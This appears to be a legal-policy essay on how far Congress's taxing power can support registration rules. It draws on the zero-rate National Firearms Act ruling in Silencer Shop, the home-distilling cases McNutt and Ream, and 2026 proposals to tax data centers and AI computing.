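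As Harlan summarized *Shapiro* in *Marchetti*, the government's inquiry must be essentially regulatory, the records must be of a kind the business customarily keeps, and they must have "public aspects". Training logs are clearly records of the customary kind, and the inquiry under a tax on all large runs should count as regulatory as long as training is generally lawful. Whether the logs have "public aspects" is less certain because the Court has never defined the term precisely. If a state made large runs a crime, an individual there would have a much stronger claim to the privilege, especially if federal officials passed the register to state prosecutors.

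Even if a developer's claim succeeded, the government would lose little revenue. Under *Grosso*, the developer would still owe the tax, and the privilege does not cover records held by other people. The tax office could estimate the amount from a chip supplier's invoices or a cloud provider's bills. It rarely had such records for a bookmaker who took bets in cash.

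## The National Firearms Act, from a $200 tax to a zero tax

Congress repaired the firearms register in 1968 and kept it tied to a tax. In 2025 it cut that tax to zero for silencers and several kinds of gun while leaving the register in place. Earlier courts had asked how much a rule must help to collect a tax, but after the 2025 cut there was almost no tax left to collect.

On August 5, 2026, Judge James Wesley Hendrix of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas held most of the registration rules for these weapons unconstitutional in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*. The government did not appeal, and in October it stopped enforcing the rules against anyone.

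### Two kinds of tax and one register

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934 in response to Prohibition-era gang violence. The Act covers machine guns, silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, "destructive devices" such as grenades, and a catch-all category called "any other weapons", which includes pen guns. It does not cover ordinary handguns or most rifles.

Businesses that import, make or deal in these weapons owe a special tax each year, now $1,000 for importers and manufacturers and $500 for dealers. For most of its history, the Act also imposed a $200 tax each time someone made or transferred a weapon, although the tax was $5 for transfers of weapons in the Act's "any other weapons" category. Congress set the $200 tax high to discourage the trade. In the 1930s, $200 was worth roughly $5,000 in today's money.

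Until 2026, a buyer could take a silencer home only after ATF, the federal firearms bureau, approved the sale. The seller had to file an application describing the weapon in detail. The buyer had to supply fingerprints, a photograph and a home address, and send a copy of the application to the chief local law enforcement officer. Approval could take weeks. Someone who wanted to make a silencer at home had to file a similar application first. ATF entered each weapon and its owner in a central registry, and possessing an unregistered weapon could mean ten years in prison.

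State police forces also had to register their weapons, although states are exempt from the making and transfer taxes. The system therefore included some registration without tax long before 2025, but only as an exception within a scheme that taxed most private buyers.

### *Sonzinsky v. United States*

The Supreme Court first upheld part of the Act in *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937). Sonzinsky had dealt in firearms without paying the annual dealer tax, which was then $200. He argued that the tax was really a penalty meant to suppress a trade that only the states could regulate.

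Justice Harlan Fiske Stone, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that every tax discourages the taxed activity to some extent. The charge was a tax on its face, and he refused to look for a hidden motive. He distinguished the child labor tax because a firearms dealer owed the tax for doing business, not for breaking a code of conduct.

Twenty-seven dealers paid the dealer tax in 1934 and twenty-two in 1935, raising $5,400 and $4,400. Justice Stone found this enough revenue to uphold the tax, and added that the Act's registration rules were "obviously supportable as in aid of a revenue purpose". But Sonzinsky was convicted of not paying the dealer tax, so the Court did not have to decide whether the government could make every owner register or whether the $200 transfer tax was valid. Later courts resolved both questions by treating the whole Act as a taxing measure.

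### Why Congress left the register in place

The Republicans who changed the National Firearms Act in 2025 had wanted to do more. The House passed a version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act that would have removed silencers from the law, and a Senate draft would have removed short-barreled rifles and shotguns as well. But they were using budget reconciliation, and under the Senate's Byrd rule, a provision in a reconciliation bill is out of order if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its effect on policy, unless sixty senators vote to keep it.

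In late June 2025 the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that ending registration would break this rule. The sponsors fell back on changing the tax rate, which plainly affects the budget. They set the making and transfer taxes at $0 for silencers, short-barreled rifles, short-barreled shotguns and "any other weapons", and left them at $200 for machine guns and destructive devices. President Trump signed the bill on July 4, 2025, and the zero rate took effect on January 1, 2026. ATF (2026) later changed its regulations to match the new rate but still required applications and registration.

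After Hendrix's ruling, 47 members of Congress urged the Justice Department not to appeal. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Daines (2026), they wrote that his reasoning "tracks precisely the position this Congress articulated" when it passed the zero rate. That overstates what Congress did, because 47 members cannot speak for everyone who voted for the bill, and the bill left registration in place. Its sponsors may well have hoped that a court would strike down the registration requirement.

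The same Senate rule would apply to a compute levy passed through reconciliation, so a senator could object to any registration rule that did little for revenue. A log of taxable operations would probably survive that objection more easily than a safety report. If the register passed, a later majority could still undermine it without repealing it, by cutting the tax rate to zero in another reconciliation bill.

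### A tax that raises no money

Gun owners, silencer companies, gun-rights groups and fifteen states brought the *Silencer Shop* case, which began on the day Trump signed the bill. Hendrix combined it with a nearly identical suit, *Jensen v. ATF*. The plaintiffs challenged only the rules for making, transferring and possessing the weapons that Congress had stopped taxing, not the annual tax on businesses or the rules for machine guns and destructive devices.

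Hendrix started from Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in the 2012 health insurance case, which described producing at least some revenue as the essential feature of any tax. The making and transfer taxes on these weapons now produced none. He reasoned that the taxing power therefore no longer supported the rules written to help collect those taxes, since there was nothing left to collect.

The closest precedent concerned the health insurance payment. In 2017 Congress cut the payment to zero, starting in 2019, but left the instruction to buy insurance in the statute. In *Texas v. United States* (2019), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the instruction could no longer be read as part of a tax because it no longer raised money. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *California v. Texas* (2021), but only because the plaintiffs lacked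 standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that lets someone sue. The majority did not discuss the taxing power. In dissent, Justices Alito and Gorsuch agreed with the Fifth Circuit that a tax has to raise money.

Hendrix could therefore use the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, though the reversal had weakened its authority. The gun owners could show standing much more easily, because the owner of an unregistered silencer could go to prison, whereas a person who ignored the instruction to buy insurance after 2018 faced no consequence.

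An older Fifth Circuit case, *United States v. Ardoin* (1994), supports the opposite conclusion. A man convicted over unregistered machine guns argued that the National Firearms Act no longer applied to him because Congress had banned most newer machine guns in 1986 and ATF had stopped accepting applications or tax payments for them. The court upheld the Act partly on the basis of what it called the "preserved, but unused, power to tax". A defender of the silencer rules could argue that Congress has likewise preserved its power to tax silencers and may raise the rate again at any time.

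*Ardoin* is distinguishable because the $200 tax on machine guns was still in the statute and ATF had only stopped collecting it, whereas Congress set the tax on silencers at zero. If the possibility of a future tax could justify a registration requirement, Congress could require people to register anything it might one day tax, which is nearly everything. A tax already enacted but starting next year would better justify registration, because this year's records might help officials collect it.

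### Could the register serve the dealer tax?

The government's main argument was that another tax remained. Businesses still owed $500 or $1,000 a year, and government lawyers said the rules for individual weapons helped ATF find those that had not paid. Someone who keeps transferring or making silencers may be an unlicensed dealer or manufacturer.

Hendrix's first answer relied on the structure of the Act. The annual tax has its own registration section, which nobody had challenged. Businesses that pay the annual tax are mostly exempt from the making and transfer taxes, so Congress seemed to have created two systems for two groups of people. In earlier decisions, the Fifth Circuit had also explained the weapon-by-weapon rules as a way to collect the making and transfer taxes. He concluded that the rules lacked the "reasonable relation" to the annual tax that *Doremus* requires.

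He then considered whether the Necessary and Proper Clause could save the rules, and asked whether they were "plainly adapted" to collecting the annual tax. He took this stricter wording from *McNutt*, the Fifth Circuit's 2026 decision on home distilling. The government relied on sworn statements from an ATF employee, and both sides accepted the figures in them:

- Between 2016 and 2020, businesses subject to the annual tax made 87.5% of silencers, 88% of short-barreled rifles, 97% of "any other weapons" and 98.5% of short-barreled shotguns.
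- In 2025, ATF refused 691 applications because of problems with the annual tax, including failure to pay it.
- Owners and businesses transferred 2,195,034 weapons covered by the Act that year.

Hendrix reasoned from the first set of figures that the rules could help with the annual tax in only about 1% to 12% of cases, when someone not subject to that tax made or transferred the weapon. He calculated from the other two sets that at most 0.03% of transfers had revealed a problem, which he called "a drop in the bucket".

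These figures are weaker evidence than he suggested. Any unlicensed manufacturers would be among the people who made the remaining 12.5% of silencers. A small number of refusals may also mean that the rule works, because a dealer who knows that ATF checks every application has a reason to pay in advance. If all 691 refusals involved dealers who owed $500, the checks protected about $345,000 in tax, far more than the entire dealer tax revenue that satisfied the Court in *Sonzinsky*.

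But the rules burdened many people for each tax problem they found, since more than three thousand weapons changed hands for every refusal. ATF might learn something useful from a list of transfers, but it is hard to see how a buyer's fingerprints help it decide whether the seller owes $500. A narrower rule that made sellers report their transactions would have been easier to defend. For AI chips, the narrower rule would require a quarterly sales report from the supplier, while the broader one would require every customer to get federal approval before taking delivery.

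Hendrix also reasoned that the 1968 limit on using registration papers in criminal cases meant ATF could not claim to need them to prosecute people who evaded the annual tax. This goes further than the limit itself, which protects only natural persons, not corporations, and does not cover later offenses. The limit also leaves ATF free to use the papers to work out who owes tax. To avoid the same argument, a compute register that keeps filings out of criminal trials should expressly let officials use them to assess and collect the tax.

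### The dollar tax on grocers

Hendrix objected more broadly that the government's theory had no limit. In a hypothetical he borrowed from the plaintiffs, Congress taxes grocers $1 a year. Under the government's theory, Congress could then require anyone who wanted to possess broccoli to file an application and give fingerprints, in case that person was secretly running a grocery.

This absurd-sounding example closely resembles the original Harrison Act, which attached order forms to a $1 tax on dealers and did not tax the drugs themselves. The government's argument about silencers was much like the one the Supreme Court accepted in *Doremus*. McReynolds raised an objection similar to the grocer example in *Nigro*, but it did not persuade the majority. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas cited *Doremus* for its test but did not discuss these similarities.

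A good answer comes from Holmes's 1916 ruling that the possession rule did not cover ordinary users. The firearms Act, by contrast, registered every private owner. A form that a dealer must obtain before buying stock is more clearly connected to a dealer tax than a form that each customer must obtain before buying one silencer.

A compute statute would probably set a zero rate for training runs below the threshold. *Silencer Shop* does not necessarily prevent Congress from requiring records of those runs. Under the 2025 law, the tax on a silencer is zero, so checking could never show that its owner owed the $200. But if the compute threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that reports 0.9 × 10²⁶ may have used 1.1 × 10²⁶, and officials need its logs to tell whether it crossed the threshold. This reasoning applies to developers near the threshold, but it is much weaker for a university laboratory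 that uses a thousandth of that amount, and weaker still for someone who owns a single graphics card.

### The commerce power that Congress did not mention

As a fallback, the government argued that Congress could regulate the interstate market in silencers and guns under the commerce power, even if the rules no longer supported a tax. The Act defines a "transfer" to include selling and leasing, and many of the weapons cross state lines. The government also said that the plaintiffs were challenging the rules on their face, so they had to show that the rules were invalid in every application, including an ordinary sale from one state to another.

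The Supreme Court said in *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), a rent control case, that a statute does not have to name the power it rests on. Hendrix accepted this but held that a judge must still be able to tell which power Congress was using, and the only one he could identify was the taxing power. Congress put the Act in the tax code under the heading "Taxes". Two unchallenged provisions mention interstate commerce or imports, which suggested to him that Congress had deliberately left those words out of the others. Congress also passed separate gun laws in 1938 and 1968 that openly relied on the commerce power.

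The Fifth Circuit had also said in *Ardoin* that the firearms Act could rest on the commerce power. Hendrix gave three reasons not to follow that statement. It was dictum, since the court had already upheld the Act as a tax, and it conflicted with earlier Fifth Circuit decisions. It also came a year before *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools and tightened the limits on the commerce power.

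An appeals court would have been most likely to question this part of the ruling. Judges usually ask whether Congress had the power to pass a law, and in 2012 Roberts upheld as a tax what Congress had written as a command backed by a penalty. Hendrix replied that the insurance payment at least worked like a tax. By the same reasoning, requiring a seller to get approval before selling a silencer works like a regulation of commerce.

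Hendrix also noted that judges in 1934 would almost certainly have rejected a version of the Act based on the commerce power, which makes it unlikely that Congress had that power in mind. But Congress rewrote the Act in 1968, when the Supreme Court was reading the commerce power very broadly. Still, the rules also covered a person who made a silencer at home and never sold it, and a court that reached the commerce power question would have had to decide whether that is commerce.

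Baltimore, Columbus and Harris County, Texas, also filed briefs in the case, as did the gun-control groups Brady, Everytown and Giffords. Hendrix acknowledged the briefs but directed his answers to the government's arguments.

Congress could avoid this dispute in a compute statute by stating that it relies on both powers and limiting the rules to developers and chips in interstate commerce. The register might then survive even if a later Congress cut the tax to zero.

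### From a limited injunction to a national policy

Hendrix blocked the rules only for the plaintiffs, the agencies and local governments of the fifteen states, the members of the gun-rights groups, and customers of the companies involved when dealing with those companies. He limited the order because the Supreme Court had held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges probably cannot issue injunctions that protect people outside the case. Hendrix refused to include the groups' "supporters" because nobody had explained who they were. The *Jensen* plaintiffs got no relief for "any other weapons" because they had not shown that they intended to acquire any when they sued. The plaintiffs had also relied on the Second Amendment right to bear arms, but they agreed that he need not decide that claim if they won on their first one.

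He delayed the order for seven days to let the government ask a higher court to suspend it, but the Justice Department did not do so within that time. In the Everytown article *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement*, Lickenbrock (2026) noted that the plaintiffs could now, for the first time in 92 years, make and buy these weapons without registering them.

The government had until early October, sixty days, to appeal but chose not to. Solicitor General D. John Sauer told Senator Chuck Grassley of the decision in a letter dated September 24, according to the timeline in The Dispute Index's *Was ATF right to stop enforcing registration requirements for silencers* (2026). CBS News, citing unnamed sources, reported in *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* that the president gave the order.

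On October 9, ATF announced that it would stop enforcing the application and registration rules for the untaxed weapons against anyone in the country, not just the people covered by the injunction. ATF director Robert Cekada told the Associated Press that a single national policy was fairer than a confusing patchwork. The policy makes an exception for buyers in about fifteen states whose own laws require the federal process (Durkin Richer, 2026, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*). Buyers still have to pass a background check and complete the standard purchase form. Everytown's president, John Feinblatt, accused Cekada of picking which federal gun laws to enforce.

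The registration sections are still in the statute, and a future attorney general could start enforcing them again against people outside the injunction. Because nobody appealed to the Fifth Circuit, there is no appellate decision on whether a registration requirement can remain valid after its tax ends, and other judges are free to disagree with Hendrix.

Two similar challenges were pending when he ruled, *Brown v. ATF* in eastern Missouri and *Roberts v. ATF* in eastern Kentucky. There seems to have been no decision in *Brown* since. The government's change of policy may make a decision less likely, because a judge could ask whether the plaintiffs still face a real threat of prosecution. They could answer that only ATF's current policy protects them, and that the Act still carries a penalty of ten years in prison.

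## The home distilling ban before the Supreme Court

Judge Hendrix took the phrase "plainly adapted" from *McNutt v. Department of Justice*, in which the Fifth Circuit held on April 10, 2026, that Congress could not use its taxing power to ban people from making whiskey at home. Eleven days later the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, upheld the same ban in *Ream v. Department of the Treasury*. In October the Supreme Court agreed to review *McNutt*.

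In the silencer case, Congress had kept the register and dropped the tax. The liquor tax still raises billions of dollars a year, but one of its rules forbids people to make liquor at home, even if they would register and pay.

### Why Congress banned stills in houses

Congress first taxed distilled spirits in 1791. A distiller now owes the tax as soon as the spirit exists, before selling or drinking any. Judge Raymond Kethledge (2026), in *Ream v. U.S. Dep't of the Treasury*, gives the general rate as $13.50 per proof gallon, which is a gallon at 50% alcohol. The tax on a gallon of ordinary 40% whiskey is therefore $10.80.

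A distiller must register the still, get a permit and put up a sign outside the premises. Revenue officers can demand keys and enter at any hour. Congress also forbids distilling in a dwelling house, in a shed, yard or enclosure connected with one, on a boat, or where someone makes beer or wine. Breaking the rule can bring a $10,000 fine and five years in prison. The government can also seize the offender's home, according to the *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that lawyers at The Buckeye Institute, an Ohio think tank, filed for John Ream.

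Both appeals courts dated the ban to a law of July 1868. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to review *McNutt*, traces the rule on dwelling houses to July 1866. The difference matters because the government's best-known evidence is an 1867 House report, which estimated that at least seven-eighths of all spirits escaped the tax. If the department's date is right, stills in houses were already illegal when the committee wrote this. The estimate shows that evasion was enormous, but not that banning home stills did much to reduce it.

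Some evidence concerns homes in particular. The Treasury Secretary wrote in 1866 that people had hidden "great numbers of small stills" in the attics and cellars of large cities to make rum. A witness told the House committee about a still in a house cellar. James Garfield, the future president, said that officers could hardly get at a small still hidden among a brewery's machinery, and Kethledge thought this reasoning applied even more strongly to homes.

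The Buckeye Institute reads the 1867 report very differently. The institute says most of the report's 280 pages are about large commercial distillers who bribed officers because the $2-a-gallon tax was higher than the market price of the liquor. Two inspectors told the committee that they had never found an illegal still hidden in a house. The institute adds that a Massachusetts congressman proposed the home ban without explanation, and it suggests that the real motive was temperance. Its evidence for this motive is thin and rests mainly on how many prohibitionists lived in Massachusetts. But it is probably right that home stills accounted for only a small part of the lost revenue.

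### The hobbyists

Scott McNutt legally distills alcohol for fuel in a shed 261 feet from his house in Texas. He also wanted to distill alcohol to drink. In 2014 the federal alcohol tax bureau sent him a warning letter saying it thought he might have bought a still. He challenged the home distilling ban in court in December 2023, along with three other hobbyists and the Hobby Distillers Association, which had more than 1,300 members. In July 2024 a federal judge in Fort Worth ruled for McNutt and the association, and the government appealed.

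Ream, a former aerospace engineer who runs a brewpub in Newark, Ohio, had picked out a five-gallon copper still costing about $600 but had not bought it. A federal judge in Ohio dismissed his suit for lack of standing. A Sixth Circuit panel held, by two votes to one, that he had standing, and it upheld the ban. Judge Mathis dissented only on standing, so no judge on the panel voted to strike down the ban.

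Judge Edith Jones wrote the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *McNutt*, which the Department of Justice reprinted with its petition. Jones and Kethledge agreed that the taxing power alone could not support a ban, and both quoted Chief Justice Roberts's statement that this power lets Congress make people pay money, "no more". The ban could therefore survive only under the Necessary and Proper Clause, as a means of collecting the liquor tax.

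### Does the ban raise or lower revenue?

Jones thought the ban could not help collect the tax because it stops people from making the spirits that would be taxed. She called it an "anti-revenue provision". If the courts struck it down, she reasoned, home distillers would need the same permits as other distillers and face the same punishment for evading the tax.

Kethledge accepted that the ban might lose the government the tax Ream himself would have paid, but he thought Congress could look at the whole market. In his view, for every home distiller who paid, many others would not, and people who could not make liquor at home would buy taxed liquor instead.

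Neither judge gave any figures. Kethledge's argument requires the ban to raise revenue, which it does only if people would replace a larger share of their home-made liquor with store-bought spirits than they would have paid tax on. Suppose that, without a ban, hobbyists would make 1,000 proof gallons a year and pay the tax on 30% of them. The Treasury would collect $4,050. If a ban stopped all this distilling and people replaced half of the liquor with store-bought spirits, the Treasury would collect $6,750. But if the hobbyists would have paid the tax on 70%, the Treasury would have collected $9,450 without the ban, and the ban would cost it $2,700.

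This assumes that everyone obeys the ban. Someone willing to cheat on the tax may ignore the ban too, in which case the ban mainly stops people who would have paid the tax. Kethledge's best answer would be that a ban makes cheats easier to catch, because an officer who finds a still in a garage does not have to prove that anyone owes tax. Taft made the same argument about missing order forms in *Nigro*. But an unregistered still is already a crime wherever it is. Dissenting from Kethledge's opinion, Mathis noted that Ream had found only one recent federal indictment of home distillers. That indictment, from 2016, charged a couple with having an unregistered still and other offenses, but not with distilling at home. The latest conviction under the home ban that Ream could cite was more than fifty years old.

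Kethledge suggested that there may be few prosecutions because the threat of prison deters people. That is possible, and Ream said the Treasury had sent warning letters to 8,136 other home distillers. But nobody in either case showed how much tax the ban protects today.

The Department of Justice makes a better argument against Jones. It points out that any condition on a taxed activity deters some people, so a registration requirement also reduces the amount of taxable liquor. If losing those distillers made a rule invalid, Congress could attach hardly any rules to a tax. The department would instead ask whether obeying the rule makes the tax easier to collect. The home ban does well by that standard because distillers who obey it work in places that officers can inspect.

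Jones's partial answer was that a distiller can satisfy a registration rule and then go ahead, but nothing can make distilling at home lawful. The government replied that the law only limits where people distill. That is a fair description for a company choosing a distillery site, but the rule is in practice a ban for a hobbyist with a $600 still, who would have to rent separate premises to use it.

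### What "plainly adapted" means

In *McCulloch v. Maryland*, Chief Justice Marshall wrote that Congress may choose means that are "plainly adapted" to a legitimate end. He also wrote that "necessary" can mean merely convenient or useful. The government and the distillers disagree about how much the word "plainly" should limit Congress's choice of means.

The Department of Justice argues that a rule need only be rationally related to collecting the tax, or at most "plainly adapted" to it, and that Congress should judge how necessary the rule is. Jones refused to apply a rational-basis test, under which a law survives if a legislator could reasonably have thought it would help. She required a clear connection between the ban and the revenue, and did not find one.

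Kethledge also used Marshall's phrase, but he read it together with *Felsenheld v. United States* (1902). Congress had required that packages of taxed tobacco contain nothing but tobacco, which stopped manufacturers from adding coupons and prizes. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement and said that, in regulating how taxed goods are made and handled, Congress may adopt any rule "which is not in itself unreasonable". The home ban easily passes that test, because stills are easier to hide in a house than in a distillery, and officers face more legal and practical obstacles to searching a house at night.

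Jones distinguished *Felsenheld* because the tobacco rule helped officials measure the taxed product, while the home distilling ban prevents it from being made. She relied more on *United States v. Dewitt* (1869). Congress had prohibited the sale of lamp oil mixed with naphtha, and the government argued that the ban would increase sales of other oils, which Congress taxed. The Supreme Court found the connection with the tax "too remote and too uncertain".

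*Dewitt* supports Jones less than she thought. The Department of Justice points out that the Court there contrasted the oil ban with the existing rules on distilling, which it said were limited to taxed articles and "plainly adapted" to collecting the tax. The home ban was already one of those rules, though the Court did not mention it. Jones also wrote that "no tax is imposed" on the articles in *McNutt*, but the liquor tax attaches to a spirit as soon as it exists, and nothing in that wording exempts a spirit made in a garage.

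*Dewitt* weakens one part of Kethledge's reasoning. As The Buckeye Institute notes, his argument that people would switch from home-made to store-bought liquor resembles the lamp oil argument the Court rejected in *Dewitt*. Kethledge did not discuss the case. His other argument, that hidden stills escape inspection, does not depend on anyone switching.

Neither judge cited *Doremus*, *Linder* or *Nigro*. *Nigro* would help the government most, because the order-form rule also barred many people from a taxed trade. The distillers could cite *Linder* and argue that Ream's five-gallon still threatens tax revenue no more than the four tablets in that case did. But in *Linder* the Court was interpreting a statute that did not mention addicts. A judge cannot avoid the constitutional question here by reading the distilling statute narrowly, because it specifically names houses, sheds and yards.

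### What else could Congress ban?

A law must also be "proper", and Jones held that this one was not, because it took over the states' police power. She wrote that if Congress may ban something at home because people there might hide taxable activity, it could ban home businesses or remote work. Ilya Somin, a law professor, agrees in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries* that the ban is not proper, but he thinks it probably is "necessary" in the usual sense of useful or convenient.

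Ream's lawyers gave Kethledge the example of a small tax on baking bread, followed by a ban on baking it at home. He answered that alcohol was unique, or close to it, and that his ruling depended on facts about liquor that nobody could claim about bread, including "a history of tax evasion as old as the Republic itself".

The State of Ohio (2026) objected to Kethledge's reasoning in a brief that fourteen other states joined. Ohio strictly controls liquor and requires a license for all distilling, so Ream would be breaking state law even if he won. But its lawyers argued that the same reasoning would let Congress tax carrying a gun near a school and then ban it, which would undo the Supreme Court's 1995 decision in *Lopez*. They also cited *Silencer Shop* as proof that the dispute was about more than alcohol.

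Requiring a history of evasion limits what Congress can do only if judges examine that history closely. Kethledge relied on a record that was mostly about fraud by other kinds of distiller. Neither he nor Jones considered a simpler limit, which is whether some of the activity remains lawful and taxed. Distilling is still lawful and taxed outside the home, so a ban on home stills can help protect the tax on other distillers. A ban on all carrying of guns near schools would leave no lawful carrying to tax, so it could not help collect anything. A court could therefore let Congress ban a taxed activity in places where people hide it without letting Congress tax an activity and then ban it entirely. That would answer Ohio's example but not the one about bread, where judges would still have to ask whether home bakers evade the tax.

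### The petitions and the grant of review

After losing in *McNutt*, the government asked all the active judges of the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case. They refused on June 9, 2026, and none noted a dissent. The injunction protects the Hobby Distillers Association's members wherever they live. As far as federal law is concerned, a member in Ohio may therefore distill at home, but a neighbor who does the same without being a member risks prison.

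Ream went to the Supreme Court first, on July 20. His lawyers asked whether the ban exceeds Congress's powers, and whether the Court should overrule or narrow *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). In *Raich*, the Court held that the commerce power allows Congress to forbid people to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use. That decision is the obvious alternative basis for a ban on home stills.

The government filed its own petition in *McNutt* on August 14. The same day, it responded to Ream in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026), which stated the question as one about the taxing power only. It asked the justices to take *McNutt* and hold Ream's petition in the meantime, arguing that the warning letter made McNutt's standing more secure. It also said it no longer relied on the commerce power in either case, though it had in *Ream* as recently as January.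 A *Wall Street Journal* editorial, quoted in The Buckeye Institute's *Wall Street Journal Distills What's at Stake* (2026), reported speculation that the government did not want to give the courts a chance to reconsider the limits of that power. The department has not confirmed this explanation.

The Supreme Court granted the government's petition on October 19, according to the docket in *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (2026). The question presented is whether the ban on making spirits in particular locations, including "any dwelling house" and any connected "shed, yard, or inclosure", is "necessary and proper" for carrying out Congress's power "to lay and collect taxes."

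At the end of November the docket listed no merits briefs and no date for oral argument. The Court has given the distillers until January 13, 2027, to file their brief.

### What each outcome would change

If the Court rules for the distillers, the effect on other tax laws will depend on its reasons. Jones's opinion would leave registration, permits, inspections and record-keeping in place. She wrote that licensing and regulating distilleries serve the purposes of taxation because they allow people to make spirits and pay the tax. Under her reasoning, only rules that forbid the taxed activity would be at risk, such as a ban on very large training runs attached to a compute levy.

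The Court could also go further and require the government to present evidence that each rule helps to collect the tax. Many more rules would then be open to challenge, since *Doremus* requires only a reasonable relation. The justices would probably also have to explain how much of *Nigro* was still good law.

If the government wins on Kethledge's reasoning, Congress could forbid a taxed activity in places where people have a record of hiding it. The Department of Justice says that upholding the home distilling ban would not allow restrictions without a similar history, so such a victory might do little to support a ban attached to a new tax that nobody has yet had the chance to evade. That ban would become much easier to defend only if the Court ruled more broadly that judges must accept any rational link between a rule and the revenue. Even then, the government would have to explain how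 forbidding an activity everywhere could help to tax it.

The firearms ruling depends only partly on *McNutt*. The Gun Owners Foundation's *Surreply*, a plaintiffs' brief in that case, quoted *McNutt* for the principle that the taxing power can only make people pay. But that principle comes from Roberts's 2012 opinion, and both appeals courts accepted it. Reversing *McNutt* would not affect Hendrix's main point, that rules cannot help to collect a tax of zero, because the tax on spirits is not zero.

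His answer about the dealer tax would be weaker under a reasonableness test, because he had rejected the government's figures partly by applying the stricter version of "plainly adapted". Under the looser test, 691 refused applications in a year might be enough to connect the weapon-by-weapon rules with that tax. But he also held that the rules lacked a "reasonable relation" to the dealer tax, so his ruling might still stand.

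A reversal would not automatically restore registration, because the government would still have to ask Hendrix to lift his injunction, and ATF would have to change its enforcement policy.

The decision could matter sooner in other courts. *Roberts v. ATF*, one of the similar firearms suits pending in August, is in Kentucky, where federal judges must follow *Ream*. The plaintiffs, who are gun owners, could still argue that *Ream* concerned a tax that people actually pay. If the Supreme Court adopts Jones's reading, the gun owners can also use the stricter test that helped the plaintiffs in Texas.

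## Proposals in 2026 to tax or register AI computing

Some members of Congress have proposed AI taxes with hardly any rules attached, and others have written bills to regulate the largest AI developers directly. These proposals come as the Supreme Court considers what rules Congress can attach to a liquor tax.

### Taxes on data centers

The most detailed tax proposal comes from Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that writes tax law. On August 6, 2026, he released the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's white paper, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). It would end several tax breaks for new data centers and create a new excise tax on data center operators, set at a "low single-digit" percentage of their gross receipts (total sales before expenses).

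Wyden presents the tax as a response to the AI boom, but it would apply to data centers whether or not they run AI. The staff define a data center as a facility that mainly houses equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information, so an operator would pay the same rate for photo storage as for model training. They would exempt internet infrastructure, most small in-house IT departments, and small local operators that don't sell to a hyperscaler (one of the companies, such as Amazon and Meta, that run the largest data center networks). All but the largest operators would get a reduction for older equipment. For example, a center with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less.

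A company that trains a model on its own chips has no receipts from selling computing to tax. The staff would therefore calculate a minimum taxable amount for the center by adding part of the price of its buildings and equipment, annual expenses such as wages and electricity, and a profit markup. The operator would pay tax on the higher of that amount and its actual receipts. The staff suggest applying this to operators with more than $25 billion in data center assets, and to centers that do most of their work for a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. In-house training would then be taxed based on its cost, not the number of operations.

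Wyden announced a further package on October 23 in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The package still combined an excise tax on data centers with the loss of some tax breaks, according to Bramwell's *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (2026).

In *Warren for TIME*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) called for an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, with larger centers paying more, but she gave no rate. A similar bill from Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour at data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion taxed kilowatt-hours.

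That rate would hardly affect a decision to train a model. If a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 35,000 chips 100 days, and each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the run uses 126 million kilowatt-hours and the tax is $1.26 million. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost $168 million.

Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax that Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first in the US tied directly to data centers' electricity use. During budget negotiations, the state Senate proposed a fee that would have raised an estimated $1.2 billion in fiscal 2028, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*.

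### Taxes on tokens and computing power

Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on the same day that Wyden released his paper. Under the bill, large AI companies would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Casar said in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that using the higher figure would stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining a token. The money would pay for a new federal jobs agency. PolicyRisk, which summarizes bills, gives starting rates of 2% on tokens and 3% on transactions, rising with unemployment.

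Casar's office says the tax would help offset the tax a company saves by automating a job, but at the starting rates it would offset only a small part. A company that replaced a worker earning $60,000 with $20,000 worth of AI services would save $4,590 in payroll tax (the employer's 7.65% share), while a 3% AI tax would cost it at most $600.

Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020, wants the government to tax AI instead of labor (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*). The Cato Institute (2026) quotes the economist Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate, calling a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation." Neither Yang nor Johnson seems to have set a rate or drafted a bill. A *Wall Street Journal* article, summarized in PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), described two versions of the tax,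 one paid by data center operators and the other by users according to the tokens they consume.

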